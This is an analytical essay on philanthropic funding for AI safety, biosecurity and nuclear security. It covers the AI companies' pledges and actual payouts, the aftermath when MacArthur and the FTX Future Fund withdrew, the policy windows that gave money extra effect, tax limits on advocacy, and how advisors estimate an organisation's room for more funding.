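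Further delays are likely after that. Some employees will give through donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor claim the tax deduction at once and choose charities later. US law sets no minimum yearly payout for these accounts. If an employee gives shares in May 2027, takes six months to choose an AI safety organisation, and the organisation then takes six months to hire someone, the gift will fund no research before May 2028.

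One advantage of the delay is that donors who hold reserves can keep funding grantees after a market fall, which would spare them the kind of squeeze that followed the NIH doubling. But people who expect very advanced AI within a few years worry that money arriving in 2030 may be too late. Employees could satisfy both concerns by committing a few years of grants early and keeping the rest in reserve.

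### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business and owns about a quarter of it. The foundation began 2025 with about $14m. Its first tax filing since the company's restructuring valued its holdings at $167bn at the end of that year, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which reproduces part of a New York Times article. During the year it gave about $41m to more than 200 groups, or 0.025% of its year-end holdings.

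The foundation has also promised $25bn for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but Newsday notes that it gave no deadline. In March 2026 it set a goal of at least $1bn within a year. By December it had approved $1bn in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. At that pace it would approve $1.5bn a year, or about 0.9% of its assets. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% a year, which would be over $8bn for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not classed as a private foundation.

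A shortage of staff may explain part of the gap. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said its team was still small and advertised more than 20 jobs, including one for someone to build systems for large-scale grantmaking. The foundation had the right to billions of dollars before it had the people to distribute them, so for now its giving is more likely to be limited by staff than by money.

A donor who wants to know whether AI safety still needs money should look at payments rather than the pledges that headlines usually report. The sums from the two companies are at very different stages.

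| Source | Pledged | Approved or set aside | Paid to organisations that do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112bn at the offer price, revocable | nothing announced under the pledge | nothing announced under the pledge |
| Anthropic's staff, with the company's additions | about $66bn at the offer price | no figure published | mostly impossible before spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | possible further shares if the price rises | shares worth $70bn at the offer price | no timetable |
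| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn, no deadline | $1bn in eight months of 2026 | several hundred million dollars in the same months, and about $41m in 2025 |

Even the last column overstates how much work has happened, because an organisation may hold a grant for a year or more before spending it on salaries and equipment. Neither company's donors publish how much their grantees have spent.

### How much could reach the three fields

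Most of this money may go to other causes. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50m for 163 local nonprofits, including arts groups and newsrooms. The foundation has also announced $100m for life sciences, and Inside Philanthropy reports an initial $250m for work on AI's economic effects. Earlier in 2026, the foundation was finalising just over $130m in grants for AI resilience, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. These grants cover biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. An equal split among the four areas would give model safety about $33m, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety work in 2025.

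Biosecurity may gain more than its share of that programme suggests. The foundation prioritises defences that work against many pathogens, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which have had few other private donors. The foundation is the largest charity in the country, but it has not announced nuclear weapons as one of its areas, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to fund nuclear security.

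Anthropic's early gifts are similarly broad. Besides $50m for Bay Area nonprofits, it has committed $200m to study and address AI's effects on jobs and $150m to a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help them use AI. It has also given $40m this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. Of this $440m total, only the gift to Public First Action (9%) clearly falls within AI safety.

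Employees' choices are harder to predict, but the totals are so large that a small share would matter. If AI safety received a tenth of the $144bn over ten years, it would get about $1.4bn a year, on top of Coefficient Giving's grants. The number of senior staff could not grow as fast as the funding unless many came from outside the field.

Some charities are building capacity before the money arrives. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has secured investment this year in a supply chain for many more phones. An AI safety organisation that hired supervisors early would run a similar risk, since it would have to pay them even if the donations never came. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned from FTX's collapse not to depend too much on one funder. An organisation that hires now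 could limit the risk by finding two or three donors who each agree to cover the new salaries for a year.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

Some people in AI safety worry that AI companies' founders and staff will favour work that suits those companies when they donate. They expect these donors to fund technical research, which helps a company build a safer product, and to neglect campaigns to pause AI development or regulate it heavily. This could happen without any cynicism, because someone who joined Anthropic believing that a careful company should build advanced AI will probably find grant proposals based on the same belief more convincing.

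The money could also affect organisations that never receive any. A researcher who hopes for a grant has a reason to soften criticism. If most jobs in the field depended on such donors, people who think the companies should stop would find it hard to earn a living there, and newcomers would rarely meet colleagues with that view. The 2005 letter from microbiologists described a milder version of this problem, in which one funder's priorities drew scientists towards the subjects it favoured.

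The gift to Public First Action is some evidence against the worry, since stricter rules on AI would bind Anthropic too. But safeguards that Anthropic already supports would burden it little, and might burden less careful competitors more. A large donation to a group that wants to stop the company's main work would be stronger evidence.

The OpenAI Foundation has a structural conflict of interest. Inside Philanthropy reports that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI, the company it is supposed to hold to its mission, and that AI watchdog groups have objected. Almost all the foundation's wealth is OpenAI equity, so a grant that led to costly regulation could reduce the money available for its other grants. In September 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had joined its board. He may improve its choice of technical projects,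 but his appointment doesn't remove its financial interest in OpenAI.

Older funding raises the same problem to a lesser degree. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Coefficient Giving with his wife Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. The couple moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson quoted in The New York Times and cited in the Associated Press article. But the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise.

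Selling their shares would weaken donors' financial interest in the company, but not the beliefs they formed while working there. Donors could also let independent grantmakers choose the recipients and agree in advance not to overrule them. To check the result, outsiders could group published grants by what the recipients want governments to do about AI, then compare the mix with that of donors who own no shares in AI companies. The comparison would leave out private gifts and organisations that never applied, but it could show whether groups that oppose the companies receive anything.

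## What happened when major funders left

The loss of a major funder tests how much a field needed the money. If the field has plenty of money and too few people, losing some of the money should do little harm, because organisations can draw on their reserves and still employ almost everyone they want. If it is short of money, good staff lose their jobs and sound projects stop. Two large withdrawals began within two years of each other. The MacArthur Foundation wound down its nuclear grants from 2021 to 2023, and the FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety and biosecurity, collapsed in November 2022.

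The damage can look worse at first than it turns out to be. Suppose 99 projects cost the same and are worth from 1 to 99 units, and the funder of every third one leaves. The field first loses about a third of its value. If the remaining funders then move their money to the best 66 projects, the lasting loss is only the weakest 33, which were worth 11% of the total. Only this lasting loss shows what the last dollars were buying, because the early loss reflects the value of an average project.

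### Why MacArthur left nuclear work

MacArthur, a large private foundation in Chicago, had funded work on nuclear danger since the 1980s. By Ruhl's figures, its $15m a year was about a third of all nuclear philanthropy. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, cites two higher shares based on different definitions of the field: 54% of $51.9m in 2018, and 45% of $81m.

In 2015 the foundation made its nuclear programme one of four "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited efforts. It wanted the world to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stockpiles. Staff hoped for a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030.

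At the end of 2020 MacArthur decided to end its nuclear security funding. Valerie Chang, who ran the programme, said in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that neither the foundation's grants nor the political situation offered a "line of sight" to the goal. Its president, John Palfrey, later said that a foundation has to end programmes if it wants to change with the times and support a wider range of groups.

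The phrase "line of sight" came from an evaluation that MacArthur commissioned from the consultancy ORS Impact. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) covered 228 grants worth $100.8m to 88 organisations, using interviews, surveys, grant reports and an analysis of debates in Congress. The evaluators found that grantees had produced many credible proposals and kept some talks between rival governments going. They also linked grantees' work to four specific developments, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and research into running American submarines on uranium unsuitable for weapons.

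None of this seemed likely to produce a global agreement by 2030. During the programme the United States left three major agreements, including the Iran nuclear deal. Gienapp and colleagues judged the treaty system considerably weaker than in 2015. They could not tell how much of the slow progress came from hostile politics and how much from gaps in the strategy or in their own data.

The evaluation supports ending that strategy more than it supports leaving the field. The MacArthur Foundation describes the report as one of several inputs and warns against reading it as a verdict on nuclear work in general. The evaluators also listed promising directions for further grants. Some people in the field thought a change of leadership mattered more. Palfrey had become president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run another nuclear funder, the Ploughshares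 Fund.

The arms control scholar Michael Krepon, whose own career had depended partly on MacArthur's grants, thought the foundation had set a test that it was bound to fail. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argued that large problems need constant management, and that each year without a nuclear disaster is a success for the funders. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association similarly pointed out that experts had been trying to end production of these materials since the 1960s. They are right that five or ten years is a short time for this problem. But Krepon's test is too easy, because a year without a disaster would count as a success even if the grants had achieved nothing. A fairer test is whether grantees changed particular government decisions, and the evaluation found that they had modest success in doing so.

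The evaluation suggests that much of the difficulty lay with governments that did not want agreements. In that case, extra staff would have reduced the danger only slightly, even if the field was short of money to pay its staff.

### What the final grants did, and who replaced the money

MacArthur spent another $30m over three years before it stopped, or about $10m a year, compared with about $17.5m a year during the Big Bet. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), about half of the money under review went to ten established organisations as flexible support. The rest paid for bringing new people into the field, for research that questions nuclear deterrence and for work on the security risks of new nuclear power plants.

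Nearly half of the ten established organisations found some replacement money before the programme ended. Most still doubted that they could carry on as before. A few grantees elsewhere in the programme said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. This is worrying because the field needs successors to its older experts, but the evidence comes from a few interviews, not staff records.

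In *'A big blow'*, Tierney (2021) told supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which he runs, that it would lose $335,000 a year, or 28% of its budget of about $1.2m, and urgently asked them for donations. He later described the centre as very stable in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, and it was still publishing in November 2026. Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, however, called the funder's exit disruptive.

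There seems to be no public count of the organisations that shrank or closed. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, reported that two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, would soon merge. She did not attribute the merger to MacArthur's exit, and MacArthur was still paying out its final grants at the time. She expected other groups to merge or close, and thought that some should. She wrote that a funder can keep a weak group alive for years without giving it enough money to do well. She also predicted, with very high confidence, a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain".

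That prediction seems at odds with her estimate of the gap, which was only about $5m a year after 2023. The estimate was low because Longview expected to give about $10m a year. Longview had hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grants at Carnegie Corporation, and had begun with a $1.6m grant to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group. But the $10m a year was due to come from the FTX Future Fund. After FTX collapsed, Longview had about $500,000 to spend on nuclear weapons policy in 2023, which would raise Toma's estimate of the gap to about $14.5m a year. Open Philanthropy, the other large funder that might have helped, was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity.

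The funders' group that Carnegie organised in 2025 has replaced part of the lost money. Its first 12 awards, which the Carnegie Corporation of New York lists, range from $190,000 to $680,000. Each pays for a particular project, so they are a poor substitute for MacArthur's flexible support, which could keep an expert employed between projects. Some of the group's money comes from Carnegie and Longview, which were already funding nuclear work.

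The same round is the best evidence that nuclear work is short of money. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports over $68m of promising proposals, of which the funders paid for $5.4m, or about 8%. Longview is raising money for this work, so it may be generous in calling proposals promising. Even if only a quarter of that sum deserved support, the funders would have needed about three times what they awarded. Many of these proposals would presumably have used people already in the field, which suggests that a shortage of experts was not the main limit.

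### The FTX Future Fund

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues launched the Future Fund in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100m that year and possibly up to $1bn. By the end of June it had committed about $132m to 262 grants and investments, and by September about $160m. Much of this went to AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruist organisations. The fund had only a handful of staff, but it could decide on many small projects quickly because it gave other people budgets from which to recommend grants.

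FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. MacArthur's grantees had up to three years to prepare, but people who had planned their next year around an FTX grant had to find other money at once.

Even organisations that had received their money could not be sure of keeping it. A bankrupt company's managers can often recover payments it made shortly before it failed, so an organisation could owe money it had already spent on salaries. Effective Ventures, the charity group that then included 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay about $26.8m, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to return a $1.25m grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The bankruptcy managers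 also sought records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5m.

The fund also drew people into AI safety during its short life. A participant in a 2026 online discussion recalled that the field had suddenly had perhaps twice as much money, and that many people who had been working in order to donate from their salaries had left their jobs and started AI safety organisations. Within months the money was gone, and more people were competing for the old amount. The participant guessed that perhaps hundreds had made sacrifices they would not have made without FTX's money. Nobody seems to have counted them.

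If this is even roughly right, it counts against the simple claim that AI safety had more money than people could use, because larger budgets attracted new workers within months, at least for junior roles and new projects. The extra applicants then made the funding shortage worse once the money stopped growing, as happened to biomedical scientists after the NIH's budget doubled, though over a much shorter period.

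Other funders gave some emergency help but became more selective. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, but it also paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and related areas while it reconsidered its standards, and then raised its bar for funding. The Long-Term Future Fund also raised its bar, and in late summer 2023, almost ten months after FTX collapsed, its managers were still appealing to the public for money. The donations that followed, with matching money from Open Philanthropy, temporarily eased the shortage.

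### Whether the weakest projects closed first

| | MacArthur's nuclear grants | FTX Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | up to three years, with $30m of final grants | none |
| Money that ended | $15m to $17.5m a year | about $160m committed in its first seven months |
| Main help from others | Longview, then a group of funders led by Carnegie | Open Philanthropy, and donors to the Long-Term Future Fund |
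| Staff | some recent entrants left, number unknown | some projects lost funding, number unknown |
| Recovery | incomplete after five years | partial within a year |

AI safety may have recovered faster than nuclear security because of its donors, not because its projects were better. Open Philanthropy was already a larger funder of AI safety than FTX and did not depend on FTX's fortunes. Nuclear security had no such donor, and the funder that had promised to take over was relying on FTX. The total number of AI safety staff also kept growing. McAleese's estimates of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, so arrivals outnumbered any departures after the collapse.

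A sceptic would say that both shocks mostly removed weak work. On this view, Open Philanthropy funded the best FTX grantees after the collapse, the strongest nuclear groups found other donors, and a careful funder would never have supported the projects that disappeared. This is plausible for FTX, because the fund had made hundreds of decisions in a few months. A higher bar for grants also removes a field's weakest projects, which would explain why so little lasting damage is visible.

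The nuclear evidence fits this reading less well. MacArthur chose the ten established organisations because it considered them essential, yet only about half had found replacement money by 2024. Skill at fundraising may have mattered as much as the quality of the work. New staff who leave first because of poor conditions are not necessarily the weakest either. A funder could test this by asking experts to rate the old proposals of grantees that closed and grantees that survived, without telling them which was which. If the two groups scored about the same, the closures did more harm than the sceptic believes.

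The evidence so far suggests that money limited how many nuclear policy experts could stay and work, although politics may have limited what they could achieve. It also suggests that money became the limit for small projects and newcomers in AI safety for about a year. Neither case shows much about the senior researchers AI safety employers say they can't find.

### The cost of relying on one funder

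Todd estimated in early 2025 that over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, through what is now Coefficient Giving. By that estimate, AI safety philanthropy is at least as concentrated as nuclear philanthropy was before MacArthur left. Many organisations get roughly 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures.

Suppose an organisation spends $2m a year and has six months' spending in reserve. If it loses 28% of its income, as Tierney's centre did, the reserve covers the gap for 21 months. If it loses 80%, the reserve lasts seven and a half months, which is hardly long enough to apply to other funders and hear back. Its staff would have to start looking for other jobs almost immediately.

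Groups can lose their main source of money even when a major funder stays in the field. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped supporting several kinds of work and organisation, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, a movement that is concerned with clear reasoning and overlaps with AI safety. Each decision may have been sensible, but when one donor provides most of the money, a group it drops has few other places to go, even in a year when total funding is rising.

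The money from Anthropic's founders and staff should reduce this dependence, though by less than you would expect from the number of new donors. Their wealth depends on Anthropic's share price, as does part of what Good Ventures' founders have to give. A crash in that price could shrink many donors' budgets at once, much as FTX's failure hit AI safety, biosecurity and the planned nuclear programme together. Donors whose wealth comes from unrelated companies are therefore more valuable to these fields than donors who give the same amount from Anthropic wealth.

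Funders can also do less harm when they leave. MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation should plan the end of a programme from the start and tell grantees about it clearly. A large AI safety funder could promise each major grantee a final year of support if it ever withdrew. After FTX collapsed, grantees would have good reason to ask whether the funder had already set that money aside.

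## Political moments when money could do more

Political events can change how much the same money achieves, sometimes within weeks. A policy window is a limited period when political conditions make it unusually easy to change a law or budget. The political scientist John Kingdon, who popularised the idea, thought a window opens when officials take a problem seriously, somebody already has a workable proposal, and politicians have a reason to act.

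The amount advocacy groups can usefully spend rises and falls with these political moments. Suppose a group with five lobbyists can usefully spend $1m in an ordinary year. In the six weeks before a close vote, it might spend another $5m on advertising in the states of undecided senators, but it would have no use for that money after the vote. A research group's useful budget changes more slowly because it depends on how many people the group can hire and supervise, and its results still matter after the vote. Lobbyists take years to build relationships with legislators, so a donor who arrives late can pay for advertising but can't do much to build trust.

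### Securing Soviet weapons in 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Days after the coup failed, the Democratic senator Sam Nunn met Gorbachev in Moscow and asked who had controlled the nuclear weapons while he was held captive. Nunn later recalled that the answers were glib, and he decided that the United States had to help the Soviets secure their weapons. He and Les Aspin, a congressman who wanted to send food, added both kinds of aid to a defence bill. Their colleagues objected to helping an old enemy, and the two men had to withdraw the plan.

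*Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) collects participants' accounts of what happened next. Six days after the withdrawal, David Hamburg, president of Carnegie Corporation, brought Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar together with Ashton Carter of Harvard. Carter's team had just finished a Carnegie-funded study of how control over Soviet weapons could break down. Carter and the senators' aides began drafting a bill that day. Two days later he briefed 16 senators over breakfast, and within a week the Senate approved $500m by 86 votes to 8. By Lugar's count, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads by the end of 2009.

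Foundations had been paying for this kind of expertise for years. Carnegie started a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983. MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5m over five years. Besides research, the two foundations paid for meetings where senators, American academics and Soviet specialists got to know one another. A former Harvard staff member said that without those relationships, the research might never have reached the senators.

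But Nunn had worried about nuclear security since 1975, when a guard at an American base in Germany told him that some of the men protecting the warheads were on drugs. His and Lugar's aides were already working on a similar plan when Carter arrived, and Soviet officials had come to Washington that autumn to ask for help. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved in December.

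Events created this opportunity, and two skilled senators used it. Donors helped by having people ready. A donor in 1989 could not have known that the Soviet Union would collapse two years later, but could have guessed that specialists in Soviet weapons would be useful in many possible futures. By October 1991 the opportunity was obvious, but it was too late to train specialists, and a new donor could have paid for little more than travel and meetings.

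Nobody seems to have established how much the foundations spent in total. If they spent $50m over the decade and raised the chance of the law passing by ten percentage points, the expected gain in public spending was $50m, equal to the cost, counting only the first $500m. Counting the $5bn that the government spent by 2005, the expected gain was ten times the cost. The case also gives a flattering picture of such funding, because historians rarely write about preparations that went unused.

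The programme was slow to start spending after the law passed, and Nunn gave three reasons. The Bush administration was unenthusiastic about an idea that came from Congress, the Pentagon had to take the money from its other programmes, and the new governments in the former Soviet Union struggled to make decisions. Carnegie helped again in March 1992 by subsidising a trip to Russia and Ukraine, after which the senators persuaded Congress to broaden the programme.

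### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

In March 2021 the Biden administration proposed $30bn over four years to prepare for future pandemics. Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told The Hill that "we will not have another moment like this in our lifetimes". By September the White House was asking for $15bn as a first payment on a $65bn plan.

According to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions in the Build Back Better* (2021), the first House version of Biden's social spending bill had $15.8bn for pandemic preparedness and the November version had $3bn, a cut of 81%, while the whole bill shrank by half. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator whose vote the party needed, then blocked the bill. The White House (2022) later requested $88.2bn for preparedness over five years, but Congress did not provide it.

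Cheaper reforms did pass. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of December 2022 (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II) was the first set of broad reforms to preparedness policy since the pandemic began, according to Sekar (2023). Its measures included a new White House office for pandemic policy. The AAMC, which represents American medical colleges, reported that Congress attached the act to a $1.7tn spending package that the Senate passed by 68 votes to 29. In 2024 another package raised the budget of BARDA, the federal agency that backs new vaccines and treatments, but took back $4.3bn of COVID-19 money, Axios (2024) reported.

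Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that Gabe Bankman-Fried founded with money from his brother Sam, of FTX, ran the main campaign for the $30bn. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, says the group hired 26 lobbyists, spent over $1m on lobbying in 2022 and ran advertisements in Manchin's state. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Guarding Against Pandemics* shows that the group also lobbied on the reforms that passed, so the effort may not have been wasted.

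The brothers preferred quiet lobbying. Sam told Harris, a journalist at *The American Prospect*, that he feared gridlock if the subject became political. Harris saw the weakness in this during the negotiations. When a bill has to shrink, negotiators first cut the items that no voters will defend, and pandemic preparedness had no equivalent of AARP, the lobby for older Americans. Ritchie Torres, a congressman who wanted the full $30bn, made a similar complaint in The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. The size of the cuts fits their explanation.

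The event was enormous and experts had detailed plans, but politicians had little reason to insist on funding them. More money in the autumn of 2021 would probably have come too late to create public demand. If $10m of advertising had raised the chance of restoring $12bn by one percentage point, the expected gain would have been $120m, but only if the bill passed. A careful donor could have seen by September that the bill might fail, because the White House had already halved its request and Manchin objected to the total cost. The annual spending bill was a safer vehicle, since Congress has to pass one in some form to keep the government open. After the anthrax letters of 2001, by contrast, Congress funded biodefence within months, before other priorities displaced it.

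### Laws and elections on AI in 2025 and 2026

Several chances to influence American AI policy came close together. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California passed a law that September requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar one in December. The 2026 elections then gave supporters and opponents of such laws a reason to spend heavily.

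Leading the Future, a network of political committees, wants light national regulation in place of differing state laws. It raised more than $125m in 2025 from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). On the other side, Public First Action had raised $80m by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

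NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54m and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still uncalled. On the other side, Public First spent over $63m, and ten of its 17 candidates won. These rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats.

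The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent $8m against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15m supporting him. Bores lost even though Public First spent more. Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee their support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2m on advertising for Byron Donalds's successful campaign for governor of Florida, but he later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

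Both networks concentrated on primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports The Intercept's analysis of election filings, which found $50.7m of spending on primaries and only 5% of direct spending in contested general elections. The Intercept attributed the retreat from general elections to public hostility towards AI. It may also reflect Leading the Future's view that primaries were the better investment, reported in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

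Public opinion probably mattered more than either side's spending. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, after a year of disputes over data centres and AI-enabled hacking. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado also benefited from years of work on state AI laws, and both will enter Congress in January. Early in 2026 a donor could have known the dates of the primaries, how much money Leading the Future had and that the public was wary of AI, but could not have foreseen the summer's hacking incidents or how well Democrats would do.

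The elections have not yet produced a federal law. Blocking one is easier than passing one, because supporters must win both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, while opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A dollar may therefore have more effect when spent on preserving the status quo than on changing it.

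### When advocacy makes things worse

Sam Bankman-Fried worried about politicising pandemics, and the same worry applies to AI. Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans in 2026, according to UA.News. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, it will be harder to get 60 votes in the Senate. Nunn's bill passed easily after a Republican joined him, although the new briefings also helped.

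Heavy spending can also provoke the other side. NDTV Profit reports that the campaign against Bores mobilised AI safety supporters, and that Brockman dropped a planned $25m donation after OpenAI employees protested. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Bores calling an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". He has an interest in that reading, and 2026 was a strong year for Democrats, so some industry-backed Republicans would have lost regardless of the money.

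Advocates of AI safety should expect similar suspicion when an AI company pays for half of a campaign. The pandemic case shows the opposite risk, because avoiding a public fight left the $30bn without defenders. Quiet work seems to suit a small technical change with a few willing sponsors, such as the 1991 amendment. A proposal that competes with other expensive promises probably needs voters who will complain if it is dropped, and advocates have to start organising them well before the vote.

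### Why foundations can pay for a study but not a campaign

American tax law makes it much easier for private foundations to fund the preparation than the campaign. A foundation that spends money on lobbying, or earmarks a grant for it, owes a 20% tax on that money, so foundations avoid it. They may fund nonpartisan research and the presentation of its results to legislators, which is why Carnegie could support Carter's study.

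Most nonprofits that receive foundation grants are 501(c)(3) public charities, which may lobby a little but may not support candidates. Under the test that many of them choose, the lobbying limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of spending, falling in steps to 5% of spending above $1.5m, up to a total of $1m. A charity that spends $2m a year can use $250,000 for lobbying, and one that spends $50m can use only $1m, or 2%.

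A 501(c)(4) group can lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no tax deduction. If a deduction saves a rich donor 35 cents on the dollar, giving $1m to a charity costs $650,000, while giving $1m to a 501(c)(4) group costs the full amount, 54% more. Money already in a donor-advised fund generally cannot go to these groups, which will matter for Anthropic employees who have put their shares in one. Large donors also cannot get around the problem by giving directly to candidates, because the limit is $7,000 per candidate for the primary and general elections combined, so a campaign needs 100 donors giving the maximum to raise $700,000.

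AI safety therefore has far more money for research than for advocacy. One former advocate estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Public First Action's $80m is about 8% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI work this year.

Some of this shortage comes from donors' caution. A private foundation is allowed to give unrestricted money to a charity that lobbies within its legal limit, and many charities lobby much less than their limit. Foundations that worry about their reputation may prefer to fund reports instead of groups that lobby.

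### Spending in 2026 or waiting until 2028

People who want donors to spend in 2026 instead of 2028 point out that the views politicians are forming on AI now will shape the next presidential campaign, and that an organisation that starts in 2028 will have no record with legislators. An extra dollar will also matter less once larger donors arrive, and it may be useless if very advanced AI comes before it is spent.

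The case for keeping reserves is that donors can't choose when the best opportunities arise. A donor who had spent everything by July 1991 could not have paid for the senators' trip, and one who spends everything on the 2026 elections will have nothing left if a serious AI accident changes Congress's mind in 2027.

A small model shows what the choice depends on. Let a dollar spent now be worth 1. If the donor waits two years, it grows to G dollars through investment. Each of those is worth m if a political opening comes and b if none does. Waiting wins when the probability of an opening, p, satisfies:

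p > (1/G − b) / (m − b)

Suppose a funder saves money that grows by 10%, and that a dollar is then worth three times as much as today if a political opening comes and half as much if none does. Waiting is better than spending now if the chance of an opening is above about 16%. This threshold changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Chance of an opening above which waiting wins |
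|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| One in five chance that money is useless by 2028 | 25% |
| New donors reduce the value in an opening from 3 to 1.5 | 41% |
| Both of these | 64% |
| Money spent now trains people who can use a later opening | 33% |

In the last row, a dollar spent on staff is worth 0.8 at once and another 2 if an opening comes. Carnegie and MacArthur did roughly this in the 1980s. They spent their money early and had people in reserve in 1991.

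Biosecurity has had two very large openings in the last 25 years, after the anthrax letters and after COVID-19. At that rate, the chance of another in any two years is about 15%, close to the lowest threshold in the table and well below the others. Two events are too few for a reliable rate, but they give no reason to hold back most of a biosecurity budget for the next emergency. In nuclear security, the next opening might be talks to replace New START, but nobody knows when those would happen. Paying to keep experienced specialists in the field is a better way to prepare for them than holding cash.

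Donors to AI safety can plan for the 2028 election, on which Leading the Future has said it will spend. They don't know how much an extra dollar will add when both sides have much more money. That uncertainty is a reason to spend now on staff, relationships and small organisations that can show results by 2028. A modest reserve for unplanned events still makes sense, particularly of money that can go to 501(c)(4) groups, because few other donors could supply it at short notice.

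## Grantmakers' and charity advisors' estimates of room for funding

A donor who decides to spend now instead of waiting for 2028 still has to work out how much each organisation can use. Charity advisors make that estimate for donors who have no time to investigate, and grantmakers make it for the foundations that employ them. They rarely publish how they reach their estimates. In 2026 some of them also argued in public about whether AI safety spending was held back by a shortage of people to assess projects or a shortage of projects worth funding.

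### How an advisor works out the gap

An advisor starts with an organisation's planned budget for the coming year, then subtracts the money it already has (apart from a sensible reserve) and the gifts that other donors will probably make. The remainder is the funding gap. The advisor then asks what additional money would buy, since an organisation usually pays for its most valuable work first.

Suppose an AI safety organisation plans to spend $6m next year. It has $2.5m in the bank and wants to keep $1m in reserve, so it can use $1.5m. Donors have already signed grants worth $2m, which leaves $2.5m to raise. Another foundation is considering a $1m grant. The advisor puts the chance at 50%, so the expected gap is $2m.

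The organisation would spend the first $1m of the missing $2.5m on keeping current researchers whose grant is ending, the next $1m on a new team, and the last $0.5m on conferences. The advisor scores each use by the good it would do per dollar, where 1 is the good a dollar would do in the next best grant. Keeping the researchers scores 4. The new team would score 2, but the organisation has only a 75% chance of finding suitable people, so the advisor gives it 1.5. Conferences score 0.6.

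| The donor's money | What it buys if the other foundation declines | What it buys if the other foundation gives | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1m | current researchers (4) | new team (1.5) | 2.75 |
| Next $0.5m | half the new team (1.5) | conferences (0.6) | 1.05 |
| Next $0.5m | rest of the new team (1.5) | nothing (0) | 0.75 |
| Last $0.5m | conferences (0.6) | nothing (0) | 0.30 |

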